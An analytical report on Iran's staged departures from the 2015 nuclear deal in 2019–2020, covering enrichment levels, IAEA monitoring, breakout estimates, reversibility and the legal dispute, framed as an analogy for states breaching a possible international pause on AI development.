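# Graduated noncompliance as leverage short of withdrawal: Iran's nuclear steps of 2019–2020 and what they imply for an AI pause

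## The nuclear deal, the American exit and the choices between compliance and withdrawal

Graduated noncompliance is the practice of breaking an agreement's limits openly and in stages, while remaining a party to it, to obtain something from the other parties. Iran is a well-documented case. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The United States left that agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed in and kept to the limits for another year. Then, in five steps between May 2019 and January 2020, it abandoned them, giving notice each time and offering to return if the remaining parties made up for its losses. If states ever agreed to pause the development of advanced AI, a member that wanted the pause to end might likewise resume forbidden work a little at a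 time instead of leaving.

### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 per cent is U-238 and 0.7 per cent is U-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. In the usual method, which the physicist Holdren describes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, operators feed a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Molecules containing the heavier U-238 move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, where the enriched gas passes from one machine to the next.

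Most power reactors today run on uranium enriched to around 5 per cent U-235, a little above the JCPOA's ceiling of 3.67 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent. A bomb is theoretically possible at that level, but it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Uranium at 60 per cent can make a powerful explosive. By Holdren's account, it would yield about a quarter as much as the same mass at 93 per cent, and matching that yield would take about four times the mass, making the weapon too heavy for a missile. Weapon designers prefer uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent.

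These percentages understate how much of the work towards weapons-grade uranium is already done, because enrichment removes most of the U-238 early. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, and uranium enriched to 5 per cent contains 19. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Holdren calculates that producing a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium takes 202 SWU from natural uranium, 58 from 5 per cent material and 5.3 from 60 per cent material. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the total work. The table adds the JCPOA's ceiling, calculated in the same way as Holdren's figures.

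| Share of U-235 | U-238 atoms per U-235 atom | Work already done towards weapons grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 142 | none |
| 3.67% | 26 | about 64% |
| 5% | 19 | 71% |
| 20% | 4 | about 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 97% |

Starting with more highly enriched uranium also reduces the amount of material needed. If $x_p$, $x_f$ and $x_t$ are the U-235 shares in the product, the feed and the waste, then each kilogram of product requires $(x_p - x_t)/(x_f - x_t)$ kilograms of feed. With 0.3 per cent left in the waste, a kilogram at 93 per cent takes 232 kg of natural uranium, but only 19.7 kg of uranium at 5 per cent. A state with a stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment work, and each further increase in the enrichment level reduces what remains. Analysts use the term breakout time for the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium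 for one bomb. Building the weapon would take additional time, and Holdren cites estimates from a month to a year.

### The bargain of 2015

Iran concluded the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union's foreign policy chief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom are the E3. In E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) the main nuclear limits were these:

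- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It would hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level, also for 15 years. Part of that weight is fluorine. The uranium alone comes to 202.8 kg, the figure against which inspectors measured the stock.
- It would keep no more than about 130 tonnes of heavy water, and 90 tonnes once a redesigned reactor at Arak was running.
- For 10 years it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, the IR-1, at its plant in Natanz.
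- For the same 10 years it could test only four more advanced types with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating any enriched product.
- At Fordow, an underground site, it would neither enrich uranium nor keep nuclear material for 15 years.

Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such a reactor can produce plutonium, the other material for bombs. According to the Arms Control Association, the Arak reactor as first designed would have produced enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

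According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had a uranium stockpile of 10,000 kg before the deal and cut its installed centrifuges by two-thirds under it. Holdren puts the uranium needed for a relatively simple implosion bomb at 20 to 25 kg, enriched to 93 per cent. By the feed formula, producing that much would take some 550 to 690 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, and the deal let Iran keep about a third of that. The Arms Control Association estimates that breakout time was 12 months with all the limits in force. That estimate depended on the enrichment level, the stockpile and the number of centrifuges, and Iran could exceed the limit on any one of them without exceeding the others, by as much or as little as it chose.

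Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplement to its ordinary safeguards agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. It also accepted daily visits to Natanz on request, instruments that measured enrichment levels continuously, and surveillance of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. If the agency suspected activity at an undeclared site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, the other parties had up to seven days to advise on a remedy, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to carry it out.

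In return, the UN Security Council was to end its earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran's nuclear program. The European Union would lift its nuclear-related restrictions on banking, insurance, shipping and oil, and the United States would stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions, including those aimed at Iran's oil sales and central bank. Relief was to begin only once the IAEA had verified Iran's first round of cuts.

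A Joint Commission of all eight participants oversaw the deal. It met every quarter, or sooner at any participant's request, and took most decisions by consensus. Complaints went to the commission first, under a dispute procedure that could end with the old UN sanctions being restored ("snapback").

### The American exit and Iran's year of compliance

Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, called the deal "defective at its core" and announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would withdraw. He objected that the limits would expire, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents Israel had published the week before on Iran's past pursuit of nuclear weapons. None of these objections was that Iran had exceeded the agreed limits. Trump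 argued that Iran could comply fully and still end up on the verge of a bomb.

Mairson (2019), in *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, describes how the United States restored sanctions in two stages. In August 2018 it restored those on gold, dollar banknotes and the car industry. In November it restored those on oil, shipping, insurance and the central bank, and blacklisted more than 700 people and entities. Many of these were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for trading with Iran. The European Union passed a law forbidding companies to comply, but dozens of European companies still left the Iranian market or dropped plans to enter it. Washington at first exempted the eight largest buyers of Iranian oil, then ended the exemptions in the spring of 2019. Erästö, in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, links the sanctions to high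 inflation and unemployment in Iran, and judges that the other parties to the deal could do little to counter the damage or compensate for it.

Iran meanwhile kept to its side of the deal. In February 2019 the IAEA (2019) reported that Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant, was not enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent, and held 163.8 kg of enriched uranium, well under the cap, and 124.8 tonnes of heavy water. In its report of 31 May, more than a year after the American exit, the agency again found Iran within the limits on centrifuges and enrichment level.

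By then the United States had made compliance harder. Iran had stayed under its stockpile caps partly by selling the surplus abroad, and on 3 May 2019 Washington revoked the waivers that had allowed these sales. According to the Iran Primer (2019), a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, Iran then had to either halt enrichment or let its stockpile grow.

### What a dissatisfied party can do

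A party in Iran's position can keep complying, which preserves the sympathy of those still in the agreement. In May 2019 Jeremy Hunt, then British foreign secretary, promised that Britain would honour its commitments for as long as Iran did. For Tehran, though, a year of compliance had produced very little. The Europeans were already getting the restraint they wanted, and anything they might have done in return would have meant conflict with Washington.

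Secret cheating has a different purpose. A state that wants a weapon may gain from a hidden plant, as long as inspectors never find it. But a secret breach puts no pressure on anyone, so it would not have helped Iran sell oil.

Withdrawal frees a party from every limit at once, but it also gives up whatever the agreement still provides. For Iran, that included the lifting of UN and European sanctions and the political backing of Russia and China. President Hassan Rouhani thought Trump wanted to provoke Iran into leaving immediately, and took some pride in not having done so. Erästö notes that Iran said it still had the more drastic option of leaving the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

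Formal suspension and announced partial breach lie between compliance and withdrawal. They can look identical from the outside, because in both a party openly stops observing some of its obligations and keeps the rest. A party that suspends claims a legal right to do so, under the agreement or general treaty law, and if the claim is sound, it has not breached the agreement. Iran made such a claim, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the JCPOA, while the European parties urged it to implement its commitments in full. Here, "noncompliance" means any departure from the agreed limits, whether or not it is legally justified.

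### The four features of graduated noncompliance

Iran announced its course on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the United States left the deal. The statement by Iran's Supreme National Security Council, *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), contains all four features that define the tactic.

Iran reduced its compliance in stages. It dropped the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water at once, but kept to the limits on enrichment level and the Arak reactor for another 60 days. It warned that it would drop other obligations "step by step". A step here is one announced departure from one or more limits, followed by a pause in which the other parties can respond. The first step was mild. The Iran Primer observed that the uranium stock was still well below the cap, so the move did not signal a rush to build a bomb. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic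 energy organisation, made clear what later steps could involve by saying that Iran could restart enrichment to 20 per cent within four days.

Iran also announced its noncompliance, which distinguishes it from cheating. Rouhani wrote to the leaders of the five other states still in the deal and spoke on television, and the inspectors stayed to measure what Iran did.

Iran described the steps as reversible. The Council promised to resume the suspended commitments whenever the other parties met its demands, and Rouhani spoke of "the reduction of our commitments, not withdrawal". That offer distinguishes a series of breaches from a gradual withdrawal, even if not every step can be fully reversed. Iran could ship out or dilute surplus uranium, but its engineers would keep what they learned from running advanced centrifuges.

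Finally, Iran tied the steps to a demand that the remaining parties fulfil their obligations within 60 days, "especially in banking and oil fields". That condition turned a growing nuclear programme into a bargaining move, and Iran's adversaries read it that way. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, called the letter intentionally ambiguous and said Iran was making threats "to get the world to jump".

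### The AI terms

The comparison with AI uses three terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A pause is an agreed halt to AI training or research above stated limits, such as a cap on training compute. A party can exceed that cap by a little or a lot, as it can with a cap on enrichment. A joint frontier project is a proposed programme in which several states would develop the most capable AI together under common rules. As of December 2026, no binding international pause on AI exists and no joint frontier project is in operation, so there is no record of a member breaching such an agreement in stages. Analysts can study the question only through models of how states might behave and published proposals, whose drafters can still change the clauses.

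## Iran's five steps and how far each could be undone

Iran announced its steps on 8 May, 7 July, 5 September and 5 November 2019 and on 5 January 2020, dropping at least one more of the deal's limits each time. Its demand hardly changed over those eight months. The Iran Primer reports that in November Rouhani was still asking for a way to sell oil and bring the proceeds home. Brewer and Tabatabai (2019) observe in *Understanding Iran's Nuclear Escalation Strategy* that either a European way around the American sanctions or an American return to the deal would have met the demand.

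### The stockpile caps, May 2019

When Iran renounced its caps on enriched uranium and heavy water, it had reached neither. Dina Esfandiary, an Iran specialist at Harvard, wrote in Good Authority that week that Iran would not reach them for several months. Iran passed the uranium cap in less than eight weeks because it quadrupled its rate of production. On 1 July inspectors found 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, about 1 per cent over the cap of 202.8 kg, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). This was still far less than Iran would have needed for a bomb.

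Iran took longer to exceed the heavy water limit, staying within 130 tonnes for six months after renouncing it. *UN Atomic Watchdog* (Metzler 2019), an Associated Press report, puts the stock at 125.5 tonnes in late August. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that opposed the deal, gives 128.9 tonnes for late October in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), and adds that Iran had exported another 2.6 tonnes since the spring. On 16 November Iran told the IAEA that it had passed 130 tonnes, and inspectors confirmed 131.5 tonnes the next day.

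### Enrichment above 3.67 per cent, July 2019

In May, Iran had left two limits in place for 60 days, one on enrichment level and one on the Arak reactor. In July it dropped only the enrichment limit. On 7 July it sent the IAEA new design information for the main Natanz plant, listing an enrichment level of up to 5 per cent, and the next day it told the agency that the actual level was about 4.5 per cent. That same day, the IAEA used its online monitors to confirm that the product was above the 3.67 per cent limit, and took samples for analysis.

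The increase was small, and Iran could have gone much further. It had enriched uranium to 20 per cent from 2010, before the deal, but did not return to that level until January 2021. Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, threatened in November 2019 to go back to the Arak reactor's original design, but in March 2020 the IAEA still found no work on that design.

### Advanced centrifuges, September 2019

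Rouhani announced on 5 September that Iran would drop all its commitments on nuclear research and development. The deal barred Iran from keeping any enriched uranium from its newer centrifuges, so operators at the Natanz pilot plant had been mixing the enriched gas back with the waste to give natural uranium. On 8 September Iran told the IAEA that it would alter the pipework to keep the enriched gas and waste separate, and inspectors found the new connections already in place on two research lines. The IAEA reported that by 25 September the cascades on those lines were collecting enriched uranium or were ready to.

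Iran also took machines out of storage. By the end of October it was collecting enriched uranium from a cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and another of 164 IR-4s. FDD estimates that an IR-2m in a cascade does 3.7 SWU of work a year, against 0.9 for an IR-1, so the IR-2m cascade had the capacity of about 675 IR-1s. Iranian officials claimed that a newer model, the IR-6, had ten times the output of an IR-1, while FDD's estimate for a single machine is seven or eight times. By FDD's figures, Iran's total capacity rose by 36 per cent between late August and early November, from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year. Advanced machines account for about four-fifths of the increase, and the first two cascades at Fordow, which started up in November, account for the rest.

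The newer machines stayed in the pilot plant. In the main hall at Natanz, Iran still ran only the 5,060 IR-1s the deal allowed. It also kept in storage most of the roughly 1,000 IR-2m machines it had removed under the deal.

### Fordow, November 2019

On 5 November Rouhani announced that Iran would feed uranium into centrifuges at Fordow, a plant that Iran had first built in secret inside a mountain. The deal had left 1,044 IR-1s there, without uranium, for research and making stable isotopes, which have medical uses. Iran wrote to the IAEA on the day of the announcement. Uranium arrived on 6 November, and according to the agency, enrichment began on 9 November in two cascades, with about 340 machines in all.

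Enriching at Fordow added only some 300 SWU a year, but the location worried people more than the added capacity. The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves* calls the step a very serious escalation because the site would be difficult or impossible to destroy completely in a military strike. In May, Esfandiary had named restricting inspectors and enriching at Fordow as two moves Iran was avoiding because others would immediately treat them as significant violations. Six months later, Iran was enriching at Fordow.

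At first, Iran enriched uranium in only part of the Fordow plant. Rouhani had spoken of all 1,044 centrifuges, but the next day Kamalvandi said that 696 would enrich uranium and 348 would continue isotope work, which Russia was helping with. Inspectors found four cascades enriching on 25 November 2019 and all six on 22 January 2020. The enrichment level at Fordow was no higher than at Natanz.

### Centrifuge numbers, January 2020

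The fifth step formally removed the most limits but changed Iran's nuclear activities the least. Iran announced it on 5 January 2020, days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In the statement, reproduced by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, Iran gave up "the last key point" of its operational restrictions, the cap on the number of centrifuges. It declared that no limit on capacity, enrichment level, stockpile or research now applied. Foreign minister Javad Zarif called this the final step and said that all five steps were reversible.

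Iran gave no numbers for what it would do next. In an analysis quoted by The Iran Primer, Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association wrote that Iran could add IR-1 centrifuges slowly and keep enriching to less than 5 per cent. To raise the pressure faster, it could install its IR-2ms quickly or resume enriching to 20 per cent.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), dated 3 March, found no change in Iran's conduct in connection with the announcement. Natanz still had 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in its main hall, and Iran was still enriching uranium to no more than 4.5 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had told reporters much the same on 5 February, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Head Notes No New Breaches by Iran*.

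The earlier steps, however, were now having their full effect. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from 372.3 kg on 3 November to 1,020.9 kg on 19 February, five times the cap. It grew by an average of about 180 kg a month, compared with 52 kg a month in the previous reporting period. The total slightly overstates Iran's progress, because 268.5 kg of it was enriched to only 2 per cent or less, in the research lines at the pilot plant.

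### Why every 60 days

The second and third steps each came 60 days after the one before, and the fourth and fifth each came after 61. Brewer and Tabatabai, like Iran itself, explain each interval as a deadline for the Europeans to provide relief. Because the interval was fixed, everyone knew when the next decision was due, and the Europeans had time to try to prevent another step.

Esfandiary offered a more specific reason for the 60-day deadline in May 2019. By Esfandiary's reading of the deal, UN sanctions could return 65 days after a party started the snapback procedure, so a 60-day deadline would leave Iran five days to decide whether to carry out its threats before the sanctions came back.

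That fits the numbers, but the evidence for it is thin. Esfandiary cites no Iranian official for it. The 65 days also begin only when a party lodges a complaint, and the European parties lodged theirs on 14 January 2020, after the fifth step. The two periods never overlapped in 2019, yet Iran kept to its interval. Iranian planners may have had snapback in mind in May, when they could not know whether the Europeans would complain at once, but the simpler explanation is enough for the later steps.

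The timing of the American presidential election may also have appealed to Iran, since several Democratic candidates had promised to rejoin the deal. Brewer and Tabatabai calculated in December 2019 that, at one step every two months, Iran would have six more chances to act before the election in November 2020. Iran took one more step and then declared the series finished.

The steps also became less predictable in content, though not in timing. Iran gave 60 days' warning that it would enrich above 3.67 per cent, but no serious public warning about Fordow. On 4 November it announced that it had doubled the number of IR-6s in operation, and many people inside and outside Iran assumed this was the fourth step. Rouhani announced the actual fourth step, at Fordow, the next day. Brewer and Tabatabai attributed the change to a feeling in Tehran that the strategy had not yet worked, and to arguments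 there about how hard to push. They thought less warning made miscalculation more likely.

### The inspectors stay

Inspectors measured most of the steps within days, and the July step within hours. Iran made this easy by writing to the IAEA beforehand. In its March 2020 report, the IAEA said its inspectors had long-term visas and regular access to Natanz and Fordow, daily if they asked. It also said that its online monitors and electronic seals were working and that Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol.

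A country that wants its breaches noticed has good reason to allow inspections. Iranian officials' figures were hard to rely on. In early November 2019, Salehi said that Iran was producing 5 kg of low-enriched uranium a day. Inspectors measured an average of 1.7 kg a day over the previous eleven weeks, or 2.5 kg counting the fluorine. Salehi may have been right about that week, since output was climbing fast, but the other parties did not have to rely on his claim because they had the inspectors' measurements.

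Brewer and Tabatabai argue that Iran also drew attention to the inspections to reassure others that it was doing no more than it had announced and was not building a bomb, because the United States and Israel could otherwise have used the steps to rally support for isolating it. The Arms Control Association did read the monitoring as a sign that Iran wanted economic relief and was not racing for a weapon. Russia's foreign ministry similarly argued on 6 January 2020 that the fifth step posed no threat of proliferation in itself, because Iran had acted under the IAEA's permanent control. In a November 2020 statement carried by Iran Watch, Iran's ambassador to the agency was still making the point that inspectors had been able to verify even the steps themselves.

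Iran did not cooperate fully with inspectors. Erästö notes that it reportedly refused an inspector entry to Natanz in early November 2019 and briefly detained the inspector. From September, Iran was also making centrifuge rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not had under surveillance, although inspectors continued to watch the manufacturing itself. Iran was much less open about its past than about the activities it was using as leverage. In January 2020 it refused access to two undeclared locations where the IAEA suspected past nuclear work, as The Iran Primer reports. The IAEA said this hampered its ability to give assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's March Reports on Iran's Nuclear Activities Raise Questions* links these sites to weapons research that largely ended in 2003.

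### Undoing the steps

Iran said from the start that it could reverse every step. The table shows what reversing each one would have required as of early 2020.

| Step and demand | Limit dropped | What the IAEA measured | What Iran held back | How to undo it, and how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019: oil and banking relief within 60 days | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium; 130 tonnes of heavy water | 205.0 kg on 1 July; 131.5 tonnes on 17 November | Higher enrichment; work at Arak | Dilute, export or use the surplus; days or weeks for the uranium stock of July 2019 |
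| 7 July 2019: the same | Enrichment to 3.67% | Above 3.67% on 8 July; up to 4.5% since | 20% enrichment; work at Arak | Reset the centrifuges, which monitors would confirm quickly; dilute or export the product |
| 5 September 2019: the same | Research limits; ban on keeping product from advanced machines | 56 advanced machines installed or going in on 7 September; product collecting by 25 September | Advanced machines in the main Natanz hall | Dismantle the machines and store them under seal; fairly easy, no separate estimate of time |
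| 5 November 2019: the same | No uranium at Fordow | Two cascades enriching from 9 November, six by 22 January 2020 | A third of the machines, until January | Stop enriching and remove all uranium; no separate estimate of time |
| 5 January 2020: the same | Number of centrifuges | No related change by March 2020 | More machines at Natanz; 20% enrichment; curbs on inspectors | Withdraw the announcement; immediate |

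The Iran Primer's estimate of days or weeks applies to a stock barely over the cap. For all the breaches together, the Arms Control Association judged in February 2021 that Iran could probably return to compliance within three months if it had the political will (reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Restoring Limits on Iran's Nuclear Program*). By then Iran had more than twice as much enriched uranium as a year before and was enriching to 20 per cent, so three months is a cautious estimate for the five steps alone.

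Getting rid of surplus enriched uranium is simple but wasteful. Mixing it with the waste from earlier enrichment brings it back to the natural level, which the deal did not restrict. With waste at 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of 4.5 per cent uranium needs about nine kilograms of waste. Mixing throws away all the separative work that went into the product, and the centrifuges have to run again to replace it. Even at its rate of production in the winter of 2019–2020, Iran would have needed more than four months to replace the surplus it held in February. Exporting the uranium would have set Iran back just as far, but that depended partly on Washington, which had revoked the sanctions waivers for such sales.

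Dismantling centrifuges gives the other parties less, because a stored machine still works and can be reinstalled quickly. Iran told the IAEA on 8 September 2019 that it would reinstall the two cascades of 164 centrifuges, and both were collecting enriched uranium by 30 October, 52 days later. Seals and cameras would reveal reinstallation at once, but they could not slow it.

At Fordow, Iran would probably also have wanted to replace the centrifuges that had held uranium, because they were contaminated, with clean ones from storage before going back to isotope work. The heavy water step was the easiest to undo. By November 2020 Iran's stock was back under the cap, at 128.5 tonnes, even though no settlement had been reached.

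### How breakout time moved

American officials and the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran's breakout time was about 12 months while it observed the deal. In November 2019 FDD estimated that it had fallen from 8–12 months to 6–10, using new modelling by the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington research group. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, a study by the same institute, put it at 3.8 months by late February 2020.

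A rough calculation shows why breakout time fell so fast. By Holdren's figures, 25 kg of uranium at 93 per cent takes about 5,050 SWU to make from natural uranium, but only 1,450 SWU from uranium at 5 per cent. If an IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, the 5,060 machines that the deal allowed would need about 13 months to make that amount from natural uranium. In February 2020 Iran had 6,104 IR-1s enriching at Natanz and Fordow. Starting with enough uranium at 5 per cent, these would need just over three months. The extra thousand machines make a modest difference, but most of the saving comes from the stock, because Iran had already done the work of enriching it.

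Albright and Burkhard make a similar but more careful calculation. They shorten the estimate by assuming that Iran would also reinstall its 1,000 stored IR-2ms over three months, and lengthen it by allowing for breakages and for cascades that perform well below the theoretical ideal. The result depends heavily on whether Iran has enough low-enriched uranium to skip the first of four enrichment stages, which turns natural uranium into reactor-grade material. Counting the fluorine, as they do, Iran would need about 900 kg at 4.5 per cent, or 1,250 kg at 3.5 per cent. They considered 1,113 kg of Iran's stock usable, leaving out material at 2 per cent or below. If the usable stock averaged 4.5 per cent, it was enough, and breakout would take 3.1 months. If it averaged 3.5 per cent, Iran would also have to feed in some natural uranium, and breakout would take 4.6 months. The figure of 3.8 months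 is roughly the midpoint.

The five steps cut Iran's breakout time roughly in half, if the estimates before and after count the same centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard's estimate for 2020 includes Iran's stored IR-2ms, and with those included, their method gives seven to eight months for January 2016. The original American estimate of 12 months assumed that Iran would leave the IR-2ms alone. On that assumption, Albright and Burkhard's method gives 12.4 months. Comparing their 2020 estimate with the original 12 months would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest a cut of two-thirds.

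| Situation on | Breakout estimate | Source | Stored IR-2ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve of the deal's limits | 2.2 months | Albright and Burkhard | Already installed |
| January 2016 | 12.4 months | Albright and Burkhard | Left out |
| January 2016 | 7–8 months | Albright and Burkhard | Counted |
| November 2019 | 6–10 months | FDD | Not specified |
| Late February 2020 | 3.1–4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard | Counted |

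The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives a range of three to six months for June 2020, because nobody outside Iran knew exactly how well the advanced machines worked or how enriched the stock was on average. The Business Standard's *How close is Iran to producing a nuclear bomb?* reports that many diplomats and nuclear experts thought even the original one-year estimate was conservative. Albright and Burkhard describe their result as a credible worst case, the least time Iran could realistically need.

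The association stresses that these numbers don't show whether Iran meant to build a bomb. An Israeli assessment that leaked in June 2020 put the time needed at six months for the uranium and about two years for a finished weapon.

### What Iran's engineers kept

The September step added almost nothing to these breakout figures. Albright and Burkhard leave out the advanced machines at the pilot plant because using them in a breakout would be complicated and would probably not save time. Their estimate fell because of the stock, its higher enrichment level and the extra IR-1s at Fordow, all of which Iran could physically undo. Yet analysts singled out the September step as permanent. Brewer and Tabatabai thought it perhaps had the greatest technical impact of all, although it made fewer headlines than Fordow. In March 2020 the European Union called the implications of the research irreversible.

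Iran was gaining operating experience. A centrifuge that runs well alone may do worse when linked to dozens of others, and engineers find out by running them together. In November 2019, for example, FDD had an estimate of a single IR-6's output but no data on how the model performed in a cascade, so it had to assume a loss of about a tenth. Iran was then running 30 IR-6s together, and by late February 2020 it was running 72. Iran could take the machines apart, but it would still know which designs broke down, how much they produced and what to change in the next version. Brewer and Tabatabai expected this knowledge to shorten the time Iran would need to deploy such machines on a large scale.

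Analysts agreed that Iran could not unlearn what it had learned, but disagreed about how much that knowledge mattered. The Arms Control Association thought it might slightly affect the 12-month breakout time under a restored deal. Relatively few machines were involved, and inspectors would notice immediately if Iran took them out of storage. The association also inferred from the number of designs under test that Iran had not yet chosen a successor to the IR-1. FDD, which was far more hostile to Iran's programme, similarly argued that a programme with 14 types of centrifuge on its list was probably failing to produce a commercially viable one. But it added that several of them could serve adequately in a weapons programme, where cost and reliability matter less.

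The association's reassurance depends on Iran using machines that inspectors know about. The knowledge Iran gained would be more useful in a secret plant. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a hidden site with 3,000 IR-2ms, fed with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, could produce enough for a bomb in about 3.1 months. Such a plant would need rotors that inspectors had not counted, which is why the carbon fibre of September 2019 attracted attention. The IAEA's reports from these months contain no evidence that Iran was building such a plant. The importance of the irreversible part of the September step therefore depended more on how far the other parties trusted inspectors to find anything outside the pilot plant than on the machines inside it.

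## Whether the steps were a breach or a permitted remedy

Iran never conceded that any of its five steps broke the JCPOA. It presented them as a remedy provided by paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Russia accepted that reading and the E3 rejected it.

### The two paragraphs and the dispute procedure

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and contains its full text. In paragraph 26, the European Union and the US administration promised not to restore the sanctions they had lifted. Iran warned that it would treat restored sanctions, or new nuclear-related ones, as grounds to cease performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The paragraph sets no time limit and does not require Iran to complain first. But it only records what Iran had stated. The other parties accepted a text containing the warning, but they did not write that Iran would be entitled to act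 on it.

Paragraph 36 of the nuclear deal allowed any participant to stop performing some or all of its commitments, but only at the end of a dispute procedure. The procedure covered complaints by Iran against any other participant and by any of them against Iran.

| Stage | Who deals with the complaint | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Joint Commission | 15 days, or longer by consensus |
| 2 | Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both in parallel | 15 days; ministers can extend theirs by consensus |
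| 3 | The Joint Commission again, with the board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| 4 | The complaining party, which may cease performing its commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | No limit |
| 5 | The Security Council | 30 days |

Without extensions, the first three stages take 35 days and the Security Council another 30, for the total of 65 days that Esfandiary counted in Good Authority. At the fourth stage, the complaining party itself decides whether the problem is "significant non-performance", the deal's term for a serious failure.

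Under paragraph 37, the Council then votes on a resolution to continue the lifting of sanctions. If it does not adopt the resolution within 30 days, its old sanctions return automatically. Any permanent member can therefore restore them with a veto. They also return if fewer than nine of the Council's fifteen members vote for the resolution, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*.

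Curtis and Lincy (2020), in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, observe that the negotiators designed this procedure to deal with Iranian violations. The last stage could only bring back sanctions on Iran, so when Iran was the complainant, its only useful remedy was the right to stop performing its commitments.

The procedure also has no judge. The parties themselves make up the Joint Commission and the ministers' meeting. Each side in a dispute appoints one member of the Advisory Board, but Curtis and Lincy note that the deal gives no method for choosing the independent third member. The board's opinion is also not binding.

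### Whether Iran had raised the dispute

Iran dates its complaint to a letter of 10 May 2018, two days after Trump announced the American exit. Zarif sent the fullest version of Iran's case to the European Union in January 2020, and the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) later attached it to a letter to the UN secretary-general. By his account, the 10 May letter opened the procedure, the Joint Commission met on 25 May, and the foreign ministers met on 6 July. These dates fit the first two stages reasonably well, since the Commission met on the fifteenth day.

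The ministers agreed that the economic benefits of sanctions relief were an essential part of the deal, and they made eleven commitments to protect those benefits. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Fact Sheet on Iran’s Reduction of Some JCPOA Commitments* (2019) lists promises to keep oil exports, shipping and payment channels open. According to the fact sheet, the Europeans had taken no effective action a year later, and INSTEX, their channel for trade with Iran, was still not working. Zarif had written in November 2018 that Iran had exhausted the procedure but was holding off on using its remedy in good faith, and Iran held off for another six months.

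Iran alleged two kinds of non-performance, the American exit and Europe's failure to deliver sanctions relief, and argued that paragraph 36 allowed it to suspend part of its commitments in response. It also claimed a right under paragraph 26 that did not depend on the paragraph 36 procedure.

The E3's reply was mostly about procedure. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020), the three ministers wrote that Iran had never triggered the dispute mechanism and had no legal grounds to stop implementing the deal. They maintained they had kept all their commitments, including lifting sanctions. In a later letter, the UK Government's *Iran nuclear* (2025), they accepted that Iran had activated the mechanism once, in July 2020, more than a year after its first step. They said the other participants had never recognised any earlier attempt. Iran's reply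 in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows that the EU's coordinator also counted only two activations, by the E3 in January 2020 and by Iran that July.

Curtis and Lincy judged that the text appears to support the E3, because a party must go through the formal process before it stops performing. Iran says it did go through the process. It told the European Union in August 2018, more than eight months before its first step, that it had invoked paragraph 36, and Zarif maintains that the E3 never objected at the time. Paragraph 36 prescribes no form for a complaint and does not require the other parties to recognise one. Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi replied in 2025 that if recognition were required, the E3's own complaint would fail, since Iran, Russia and China all rejected it.

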